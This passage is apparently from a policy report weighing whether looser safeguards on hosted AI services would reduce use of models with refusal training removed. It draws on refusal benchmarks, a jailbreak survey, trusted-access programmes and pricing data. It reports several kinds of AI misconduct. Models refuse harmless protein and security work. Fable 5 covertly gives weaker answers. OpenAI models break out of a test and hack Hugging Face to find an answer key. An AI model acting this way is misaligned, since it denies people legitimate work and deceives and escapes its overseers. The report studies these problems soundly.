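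10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% is not very reliable. A language model sorted the applications in a single pass, no human checked the results, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. The definition of "malicious" covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of legal erotic fiction.

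Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues read 229 such applications and judged 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. Most of the others were harmless tools that people run on their own computers. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the true share need not fall between their figures, but a quarter looks high.

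Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 commercial websites ran on models from their list. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the websites came from directories that list only adult services, which inflates the share offering role-play. About 71% of the websites charged their users, and one role-play site with over 14,000 active users sold subscriptions for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Its subscribers paid at least as much as a mainstream chatbot subscription costs, so they weren't using it to save money.

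10a Labs also found that the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool flooded the hosting site with new models. It coincided with improvements to a service that lets developers install a model in one step. That service appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading directly from the hosting site. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the service offers it by default.

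10a Labs concludes that the growth of applications depends more on ease of deployment than on the number of models. This is plausible, but the evidence is only that applications grew as deployment became easier. AI also made it much easier to write software of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs did not check whether applications built on ordinary open-weight models grew just as fast. If the conclusion is right, Newell's point about service also applies to models without safeguards, and safeguarded services have to compete with an alternative that is becoming more convenient.

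Some developers who use models without safeguards may have wanted a free model for sorting documents and taken the first one that installed easily. 10a Labs treats the missing safeguards as a deliberate choice in every case, but these developers may not have chosen the model for that reason. An equally convenient model with safeguards would probably have suited them just as well.

### Why downloads are not users

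The repositories that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million downloads in total, about as many as one popular ordinary model (38.4 million). This suggests that models without safeguards are a small part of the open-weight ecosystem. We can't tell how many people use them, because the hosting site doesn't publish downloads per person. Someone who rents computers to run a model may download it again for each new machine, while someone else may download it once and use it daily, or never open it. The site also had no download figures for almost a tenth of the repositories.

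Downloads are misleading even for comparing models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists 476 million total downloads for Meta's open-weight models and 128 million for those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it also reports usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of hosted models. Two DeepSeek models accounted for up to 75.6% of the text processed with open models there in June 2025, and by August Meta's share had fallen to zero.

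Download counts can also misrepresent which versions people want. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only about 10% of downloads. The 10% is rough because the labels that identify compressed models are often missing, but it still suggests that many of the copies 10a Labs counted have few users.

A platform such as OpenRouter measures use directly, but only on its own servers. Altered models most commonly have about 8 billion parameters and fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. People often run models this small at home, where no platform can measure their use.

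### What people do with ordinary open-weight models

OpenRouter has the best data on what people do with open-weight models in general. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) processed up to November 2025. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming for 15% to 20%.

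These were nearly all ordinary models. Only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025. The 52% therefore shows that people like to role-play with open-weight models, but it doesn't show that they needed an uncensored one.

Most of the role-play wasn't sexual either. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were classified as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. If the adult share was the same for open-weight models, about 8% of their tokens were for adult role-play. The study did not report the actual figure, which could be higher because people who want explicit material may prefer open models.

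The share of role-play handled by closed models, which companies offer only as a hosted service, fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models gained because content filters restrict them less. They did not test this explanation, and open models are also cheaper, which matters when a single story can run for hours.

The study is also limited to one platform, whose customers are more technical than the general public. The categories come from about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People may be less willing to share their sexual or criminal requests. Employees of OpenRouter wrote the study with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, and both companies gain if the market for many competing models looks large.

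The mix has also changed since. By April 2026, programming made up 37% of categorised tokens across all models and technology 26%, followed by role-play and science, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Programming and role-play still made up a larger share of use for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Role-play's smaller share of tokens doesn't mean that fewer people do it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. By that summer, most of the tokens came from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026). An agent uses roughly fifteen times as many tokens per request as a person does, so a few programmers with agents can use more tokens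 than a large number of people writing stories.

### What users say

There seems to be no survey of people who run models without safeguards. The closest is a survey about jailbreaking, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which covered 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week in the summer of 2024. Of those who answered the question, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them anything. About 28% had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give.

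Together, these answers mean that about two-thirds of the people who had had a request refused tried to get around the refusal. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt, which could include rewording the question, and did not ask whether it worked. One person who tried had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

About half of those who tried said they wanted specific information. Similar numbers said they were doing it for fun or to see what the chatbot could do, and people could give more than one reason. Fewer unnecessary refusals would help the people who wanted information, but would do little for those testing the limits, because they are drawn to the refusals themselves and any safeguard will give them something to test.

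The people surveyed were using hosted chatbots, and most had probably never heard of an altered model. But the survey suggests that when a chatbot refuses a request, people usually first try again with the same chatbot. Going elsewhere takes more effort, so people who do it probably get refused often or care a lot about the answer.

### Why people want a model without safeguards

People use AI models without safeguards for roughly six kinds of reasons: fiction, professional work, privacy, cost, objection to company rules, and crime. One person can have several. A safeguarded service would have to offer something different to address each reason, and it can't address some of them.

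Sexual or violent fiction is probably the largest specific reason people use models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the models on their list for declared purposes and found 3,446 models for explicit role-play and 2,369 for explicit stories, compared with 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive security. Another 5,056 promised uncensored content in general, and many models had more than one purpose. Some of the demand is for fiction that isn't pornographic. An Android Authority writer who writes thrillers as a hobby recommends unlocked local models because ChatGPT "just doesn't go all that far" when he researches a dark plot.

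To win these users over, a safeguarded service would have to write explicit and violent fiction for adults. That is easier to allow than most of what chatbots refuse, because it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Models without safeguards are also weaker competition than they seem, since they complied with only 40% of prompts for adult content in Lin and colleagues' tests, the lowest rate of eleven categories. But some users want sexual material about children, which Lin and colleagues found on one of the role-play sites, and no service should provide that. Others won't want a company to keep a record of their fantasies, however permissive it is.

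Safeguarded models often refuse ordinary questions from professionals whose work looks dangerous, including those in coding, medicine and offensive security. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models meant for these three fields. Security researchers use models without safeguards to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots, according to experts who spoke to Michigan Public. These users want correct answers, so a more capable model that would answer their questions should appeal to them strongly.

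A company can't tell legitimate users from attackers by their questions alone, but it could check who they are and then give them a model that refuses fewer requests in their field. Such a trusted access programme would suit a security firm or a hospital better than a self-taught researcher with no employer to vouch for them. Better-judged safeguards may be enough to let a doctor ask about a lethal dose without vetting.

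Privacy is a common reason to run a model at home. FlowingData's *Running an LLM on your laptop* (2025) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which the ethicist Giada Pistilli warns that personal stories people tell a chatbot may end up "cooked into" later models. Demand for privacy may still grow, since 54% of users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that companies could train models on their conversations, and 77% weren't sure whether they could opt out.

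A safeguarded service could promise not to train on conversations and to delete them quickly, but it can't easily promise not to look at them, because monitoring for misuse is one of its safeguards. An ordinary open-weight model on a laptop is just as private as one with its refusal training removed. For people who care only about privacy, the best replacement for a model without safeguards is therefore a good ordinary model that is easy to install, and a hosted service may never satisfy them.

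Cost also explains why people choose open models. The share of OpenRouter requests going to models priced below $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% in January 2026 to 41% by June, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). But an ordinary open-weight model costs no more to download and run than an altered one of the same size, so cost explains why people choose altered models only when the altered one is the default, or when a free safeguarded service reaches its limit before a long role-play ends. More generous free limits would help in the second case.

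Some people object to the rules themselves, or to who makes them. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Michigan Public that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. If a company published its rules, explained its refusals and let users appeal, that might satisfy people who think particular rules are silly, but it won't satisfy people who think no company should be making them. This second group may have an outsized influence because some of them build the tools that other people use.

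Finally, some users want help with crime. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another recommended a tool for removing them. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for a list of models and found only 32 listings that involved them, for purposes that included malicious code, hacking and erotic role-play. That count is a poor guide to the total, because criminals have good reason not to advertise and the search could find only listings that named a model.

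A safeguarded service can't compete for these requests, and the people who make them may be just as dangerous if they use it for their harmless requests. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers developed ransomware by using an altered model together with a more capable safeguarded one. For a criminal who works that way, better access to safeguarded models makes the altered model more useful.

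## What happens when a safeguarded AI service becomes stricter, looser or unavailable?

Some users leave when a safeguarded service becomes stricter, but the best-documented ones went to ordinary open-weight models, which keep their refusal training. Nobody has shown that loosening a service draws people away from models without safeguards. There is much less evidence than for piracy, where researchers could count pirated downloads before and after NBC took its shows off iTunes. When an AI company changes its safeguards, outsiders mostly see complaints, test scores and a few first-hand accounts.

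### A story game adds a filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which an AI model writes the story together with the player. Its developer, Latitude, launched it in late 2019, and it soon had over a million players. In early 2021 Latitude learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, which supplied the game's models, banned such content, and Latitude rushed out a filter. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had very little time to build its own, and the alternative was to adopt OpenAI's filter, which would also have ruled out ordinary sex and fantasy violence.

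The filter, which Latitude began testing on 26 April 2021, blocked far more than it should have. Utah Business reported that a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could set it off. The filter also applied to private stories, and Latitude's staff read some of them. Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake, and others for text that the model had written. Many players accepted a ban on sexual content about children but objected to the false alarms and the loss of privacy, and feared that the list of banned subjects would grow.

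Within days, a new rival built on an open-weight model had over 6,000 members on its chat server, before its product had reached early testing. AI Dungeon's rating in Google's app store fell from a peak of 4.8 to 2.6. Neither number measures use. Joining a chat server is free and takes a minute, and the new members may have kept playing AI Dungeon. Even if all of them left, 6,000 is less than 1% of a million players.

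This is still the closest of these cases to the shift the proposal is meant to prevent, because the rival attracted people by promising less oversight. Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and changed its main model supplier. It says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it hasn't published figures on how many players left or came back.

### How often do models refuse legitimate work?

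Safeguards have become more sophisticated since 2021, but some still block a large share of legitimate requests in certain fields. *RefusalBench* measured this in May 2026 with 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. One protein is a harmless human one, another comes from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models and had other AI models judge the answers.

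Refusal rates across all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts about harmless human proteins measure over-refusal. The researchers also wrote 15 explicit requests for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose, which every model should have refused.

| Model | Refused: harmless human proteins | Refused: toxins and most controlled pathogens | Refused: openly harmful requests |
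|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

In the earlier worked example, a second model became worth having once a service refused more than about 7% of a user's requests. Six of the 19 models refused more than that even when the protein was harmless. Most people rarely ask about protein design, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the average user is refused. But a protein designer could find some of these models unusable.

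Kimi K2.6, the strictest model in the test, and Llama 3.3, the most permissive, are both open-weight. Someone who leaves a hosted chatbot for an ordinary open-weight model may therefore meet almost no refusals, or more than before. The researchers reached all the models through hosted services, so some refusals may come from the host's filters and would disappear on a private computer. A protein designer who moved from Claude to GLM-5 would get answers to nearly every harmless question, and GLM-5 still refused about three-quarters of the openly harmful requests. This move would reduce safety, but much less than a move to an altered model would.

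Grok 4.20's results suggest that a model can refuse most dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. *RefusalBench* scores models by subtracting the first column of the table from the second, which gives Grok about 79 points, Opus 4.5 about 67 and Opus 4.7 only 23. This score overrates strict models because it counts every refusal in the second column as correct. One prompt in that column is a request for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which a researcher might want in order to detect or neutralise the toxin.

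Successive versions of Claude Opus were tested on the same prompts, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on changes to Anthropic's models and filters. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused every prompt that 4.6 refused, plus 23 more, 21 of which involved harmless human proteins. Version 4.6 already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so on this test the stricter version blocked a lot more legitimate use while adding almost no protection.

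It may have gained protection that the test couldn't detect, such as against people who disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one. But other research suggests that current safeguards are poor at this too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. These agents refused a significant share of routine biology tasks and missed many threats that the testers had concealed, partly because refusals depended on how a request was worded. Marshall et al. (2026) describe the same two failures across the market, with some models freely giving high-risk biological information and others refusing harmless science.

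None of these tests followed a real scientist after a refusal. They measure how much reason people have to leave, not how many do.

### Claude Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Automatic classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Developers who used Fable through their own software got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

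*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several independent testers who measured how often this happened. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of tasks in its general test of economically useful work went to the older model. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

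Refusals barely changed Fable's overall score from Vals AI, which was 75.1% with the fallback turned on and 74.9% when every refusal counted as a failure. But on a test of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.2% to 55.6% and its rank from second to 94th. Over-refusal can therefore make a model much less useful to a particular group while barely changing its average score.

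Falling back to an older safeguarded model can remove a user's reason to switch to a model without safeguards. In the worked example, a refused task was worth nothing to the user, and a model without safeguards could recover 70 cents of the dollar. If the older safeguarded model recovers 90 cents, the user gains nothing by switching. The Batch's figures suggest that the loss from the fallback can be modest. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate on tasks that went to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference may not be due only to the weaker model.

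Fable initially gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling users. Researchers were furious, although Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was too hard or the company held something back, and may start to doubt other answers too. Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the limits visible. It also admitted that its classifiers were flagging harmless requests and promised to flag fewer of them.

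The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning in AI models, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable because of monitoring. Fable's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Refusing fewer harmless requests would not have changed the foundation's decision.

### Where refused professionals went

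In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped the bounds of a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose business depends on open models, according to The Batch's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The models were looking for the test's answer key. Hugging Face's security team first tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Both blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

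The team then ran GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

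That advice may matter more than the single switch, because a team that follows it will have the alternative ready for every later task. The team may then be hard to win back, like people who have learned to pirate.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, had a similar experience that summer. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), he describes asking two AI agents, one running on Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in his team's own open-source software. One agent stopped partway through, and the other proposed continuing with a less capable model. His team finished the review with two ordinary open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He adds that several security officers have complained to him about refusals.

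Ng's team could have fallen back on a weaker safeguarded model but used open models instead, so a fallback like this isn't always enough to keep a user. The team may have judged the open models better, or preferred open models on principle. Ng was also promoting the software under review, which runs AI agents on any model, and his team used it to finish the job.

Both accounts are anecdotes from people who support open models, and they don't show how common such switches are. Their descriptions of what happened are credible, since the refusals they describe match Vals AI's measurements. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

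Hugging Face and Ng's team each used an ordinary open-weight model and did not need one with its safeguards removed. If that is typical of security professionals, over-refusal by hosted services drives customers away but adds little to the use of altered models, and reducing it would win back people who were never using altered models. The professionals described in the previous section, who do use altered models, may have needed something that ordinary open-weight models also refuse, or they may never have tried an ordinary one.

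### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month after OpenAI responded. The block is the best natural experiment on AI access so far, because it was sudden and people in neighbouring countries kept the service.

To look for signs that Italians were getting around the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the working week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 10% for the type of connection that is hardest to block and barely changed for the standard type.

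Searches show that people wanted to get around the ban, and the Tor figures show that some did. The researchers didn't have daily data on VPN use, which would be a better measure. According to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*, one VPN seller said its Italian traffic rose by 400%, but the seller had an obvious interest in publicising that number.

The effect on people's work is less clear. In the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who publish code on GitHub. Italians who belonged to a company or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software in the first two business days of the ban. After that, the gap disappeared. But only about 2% of these programmers released a new version on a given day, and the researchers found no significant change in their three other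 measures of output.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the larger study that replaced the earlier one, covered more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant effect on overall output. The 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to the ban's effect. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. However, Italian programmers became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or other task), which suggests that the ban disrupted some routine work.

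The ban also left other AI tools available, including Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Neither study measured how many people switched to them, or to open-weight models, which were much weaker in 2023 than they are now. Both studies' data end within two weeks of the start of the ban, so they can't show what people did once ChatGPT came back. They do show that many people first tried to get back to the service they already used. In the British survey of chatbot users, people whose requests were refused also tended to try again with the same chatbot.

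### Fable 5 disappears for nineteen days

The US licence rule that led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models in June 2026 came three days after Fable 5's release. The government was acting on reports of a jailbreak. Anthropic said, according to SC Media, that the jailbreak included asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restriction. They argued that secure code review is defensive work and that other models could do the same, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the open-weight Kimi 2.7.

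Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 1 July. In principle the interruption was an excellent natural experiment, because one leading model disappeared overnight while its competitors were unaffected. But no published figures seem to show where Fable's users went. They had used it for three days at most, so few could have come to depend on it, and they could use the obvious replacement, Claude Opus 4.8, through the same account.

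The effect of Fable's return will also be hard to measure because its terms had changed. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and then had to buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. Anthropic also announced that some routine work, including coding and debugging, would now fall back to Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). This made the service stricter, at least for programmers, three weeks after Anthropic had promised fewer false alarms. If fewer people used Fable in July than in its first days, the cause could be the interruption, the price or the new safeguards.

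### Fewer refusals for vetted users

OpenAI started a trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The programme is now called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers.

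Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Hugging Face had been trying to do this kind of work a month before Blue opened. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for tasks such as breaking into a client's systems with permission. Only organisations can apply for Red. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and secure their account with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

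A self-taught researcher with no employer can therefore apply to Daybreak, but some people who use models without safeguards would not want to, because they would have to identify themselves and OpenAI could still store their conversations. Users also aren't allowed to pass their access on to customers, so a small firm can't build a product on it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved security companies, including IBM and CrowdStrike, can use the models on behalf of clients outside the programme.

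Vetted individuals who want fewer refusals also have to use an older model. OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and refuse less only for Red users.

OpenAI's guide doesn't say how long approval takes, and a company under attack can't wait days for permission to analyse its own logs. A trusted access programme or an open-weight model helps in an emergency only if the company has joined the programme or installed the model beforehand.

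The programme has grown quickly, and OpenAI has since reported thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was much smaller in June 2026, when about 200 members had access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking skills. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who criticised the open letter about Fable, pointed out that most defenders would therefore still lack Mythos's abilities whatever happened to Fable.

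We can't tell from these membership numbers whether trusted access displaces the use of other models. Some members may have given up an altered model, while others may have given up an ordinary open-weight one or never left OpenAI. OpenAI could find out fairly easily because it reviews every application. It could ask applicants which models they use, approve suitable applicants in random order, and compare those already admitted with those still waiting. Trusted access is a sensible idea, but its effect on the use of models without safeguards will remain unmeasured until a company does something like this.

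### OpenAI plans an adult mode and drops it

Many people seem to use models without safeguards for sexual fiction, so letting adults write it with ChatGPT would have been the most direct test of the proposal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

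OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT partly for technical reasons, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this reliably was harder than its engineers had expected. Models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The company estimated users' ages with AI instead of checking documents, and it got about one user in ten wrong. Across hundreds of millions of users, that error rate could let in many children or keep out many adults.

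OpenAI's advisers feared that erotic conversations would lead to unhealthy emotional attachment. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the feature was related to the company's mission, and some investors saw little money in it compared with the damage it could do to the company's reputation. They had also just watched Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generate sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*.

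The adult mode shows that allowing explicit fiction can be hard for a large company, even though it looked like an easy concession. A small role-play site has no business customers to embarrass and attracts fewer lawsuits, so it can profit from a market that OpenAI considers too small for the risk. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that she expects the big companies to leave this market to smaller, more entrepreneurial ones. Her forecast fits the earlier finding that most of the commercial websites built on models without proper safeguards offered sexual role-play.

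Because OpenAI never launched the adult mode, nobody knows whether it would have drawn people away from those sites. Launching it in one country before another would have been a good natural experiment.

### Can looser access add to the danger?

Whenever a service loosens its safeguards, some people with bad intentions get a more helpful model. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An attacker could lie on the form, take over a member's account or already work for an approved company. The physical security key makes stolen passwords less useful, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI announced plans in August for stronger protection against unauthorised users, but neither measure stops a dishonest insider.

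One such person could do more damage than someone with an altered open-weight model, because hosted models are usually more capable. OpenAI partly accepts this reasoning, since it says that models trained to be more permissive need tighter control over who uses them and how. It may also limit access where it can't see what users are doing, and it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Loosening restrictions only for vetted and monitored users is therefore much less risky than loosening them for everyone.

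The benefit has to be weighed against that risk, and it is unproven for the purpose of this proposal. If the people who join a trusted access programme would otherwise have used an ordinary open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, admitting them doesn't reduce the use of altered models. Admitting them may still be worthwhile, because defenders with better tools can fix more flaws before attackers find them. But that is a separate argument for looser access, which would hold even if nobody had removed a model's safeguards.

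Anthropic could remove some refusals with little loss of safety. On *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.5 refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.7 and still refused every prompt in the most dangerous group. It is harder to decide which security requests to refuse. Ng wanted an agent to find the flaws in his own team's code, and Fable's safeguards flagged the request. Weeks earlier, the US government had treated a very similar request, to read a body of code and fix its flaws, as a jailbreak serious enough to justify restricting the model. Anthropic can't satisfy both Ng and the government without knowing who is asking and whose code it is.

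## Do lower prices and better quality draw users to safeguarded models?

Lower prices move users from one hosted model to another, but nobody has measured whether they draw people away from models without safeguards. Most of the data come from OpenRouter, where nearly every model is an ordinary one. The data show how much AI users care about price and quality, but not what they do after a model refuses a request.

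### How much does use respond to price?

On OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, a price elasticity of about −0.06, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. This doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic halved the price of Claude, because the figure comes from a trend line across many different models, and better models usually cost more. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and had roughly 8,500 times as much use as a small Qwen model that cost 5 cents, which people passed over because it was weak.

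Fradkin (2025) pointed out in *Demand for LLMs* that answering this question would require price changes within a single model. Later that year, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so they compared how much use each host got. The price elasticity was −1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and −1.11 with further adjustments for each host and each day. When they ignored quality differences between models, the estimate was −0.55, about half as large.

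Much of that response comes from customers switching between hosts of an identical model, which takes almost no effort. Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to respond much less. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response is automatic.

### A discount in the summer of 2026

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers got 50% off Terra and Luna but paid full price for Sol. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own prices by 20% for Terra and about 80% for Luna, partly under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Together, the discounts lowered OpenRouter customers' prices by 60% for Terra and about 90% for Luna.

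OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold with a 60% price cut and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold with a 90% cut, while use of Sol rose only 1.1-fold. These figures imply price elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra (ln 5.6 ÷ ln 0.4) and −1.1 for Luna (ln 13.8 ÷ ln 0.1). Both probably overstate how much users responded to price. Some buyers may have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own service to get the discount. Use of the two models also averaged 38% more after the discount ended than during it, so something besides price was also driving their growth.

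OpenRouter emphasises that three-quarters of the market share Terra and Luna gained came from other companies. Those companies lost 5.3 percentage points of share, but their models still processed slightly more text than before because the whole market grew. The discount therefore brought a lot of new use but did little to visibly reduce use of competitors' models, though they might have grown faster without it. This is a warning for the proposal, because a cheap safeguarded model doesn't make a person less dangerous if they still use a model without safeguards as much as before.

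Even the new use is hard to interpret, because token use can rise without users doing more tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Prices fell over those months, but the study could not establish whether lower prices caused the increase.

### Do new models replace old ones?

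Launches of better models also seem to create more use than they displace. Fradkin examined three launches from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on use of DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook all the models he compared it with, but use of those models didn't fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in use of other models. The market was growing so fast that he could easily have missed a small displacement, and he had no comparison group.

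He also found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, each relied on a mix of models. But each app has many users, and each user might stick to one model. Demirer and colleagues had better data on this from Microsoft's cloud service, where they could follow individual firms. Just over half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest relied on one model for more than 90% of their use.

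In the earlier worked example, a user whose requests are often refused keeps two models. Most of the firms did not keep two, but nearly all the widely used models on Microsoft's service came from OpenAI, so adding a second one would have done little to avoid refusals.

### What does safeguarded access cost now?

The cheapest closed models now cost so little that price can hardly deter a casual user. The table gives prices from programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). The last column shows the cost of 1,000 short exchanges, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens in each.

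| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 short exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leading closed model | $8 | $40 | $28 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hosted open-weight model | $2 | $10 | $7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Closed, also in Google's free tier | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheap closed model | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.35 |

(Kimi's developer, Moonshot, launched it as a hosted service in October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.)

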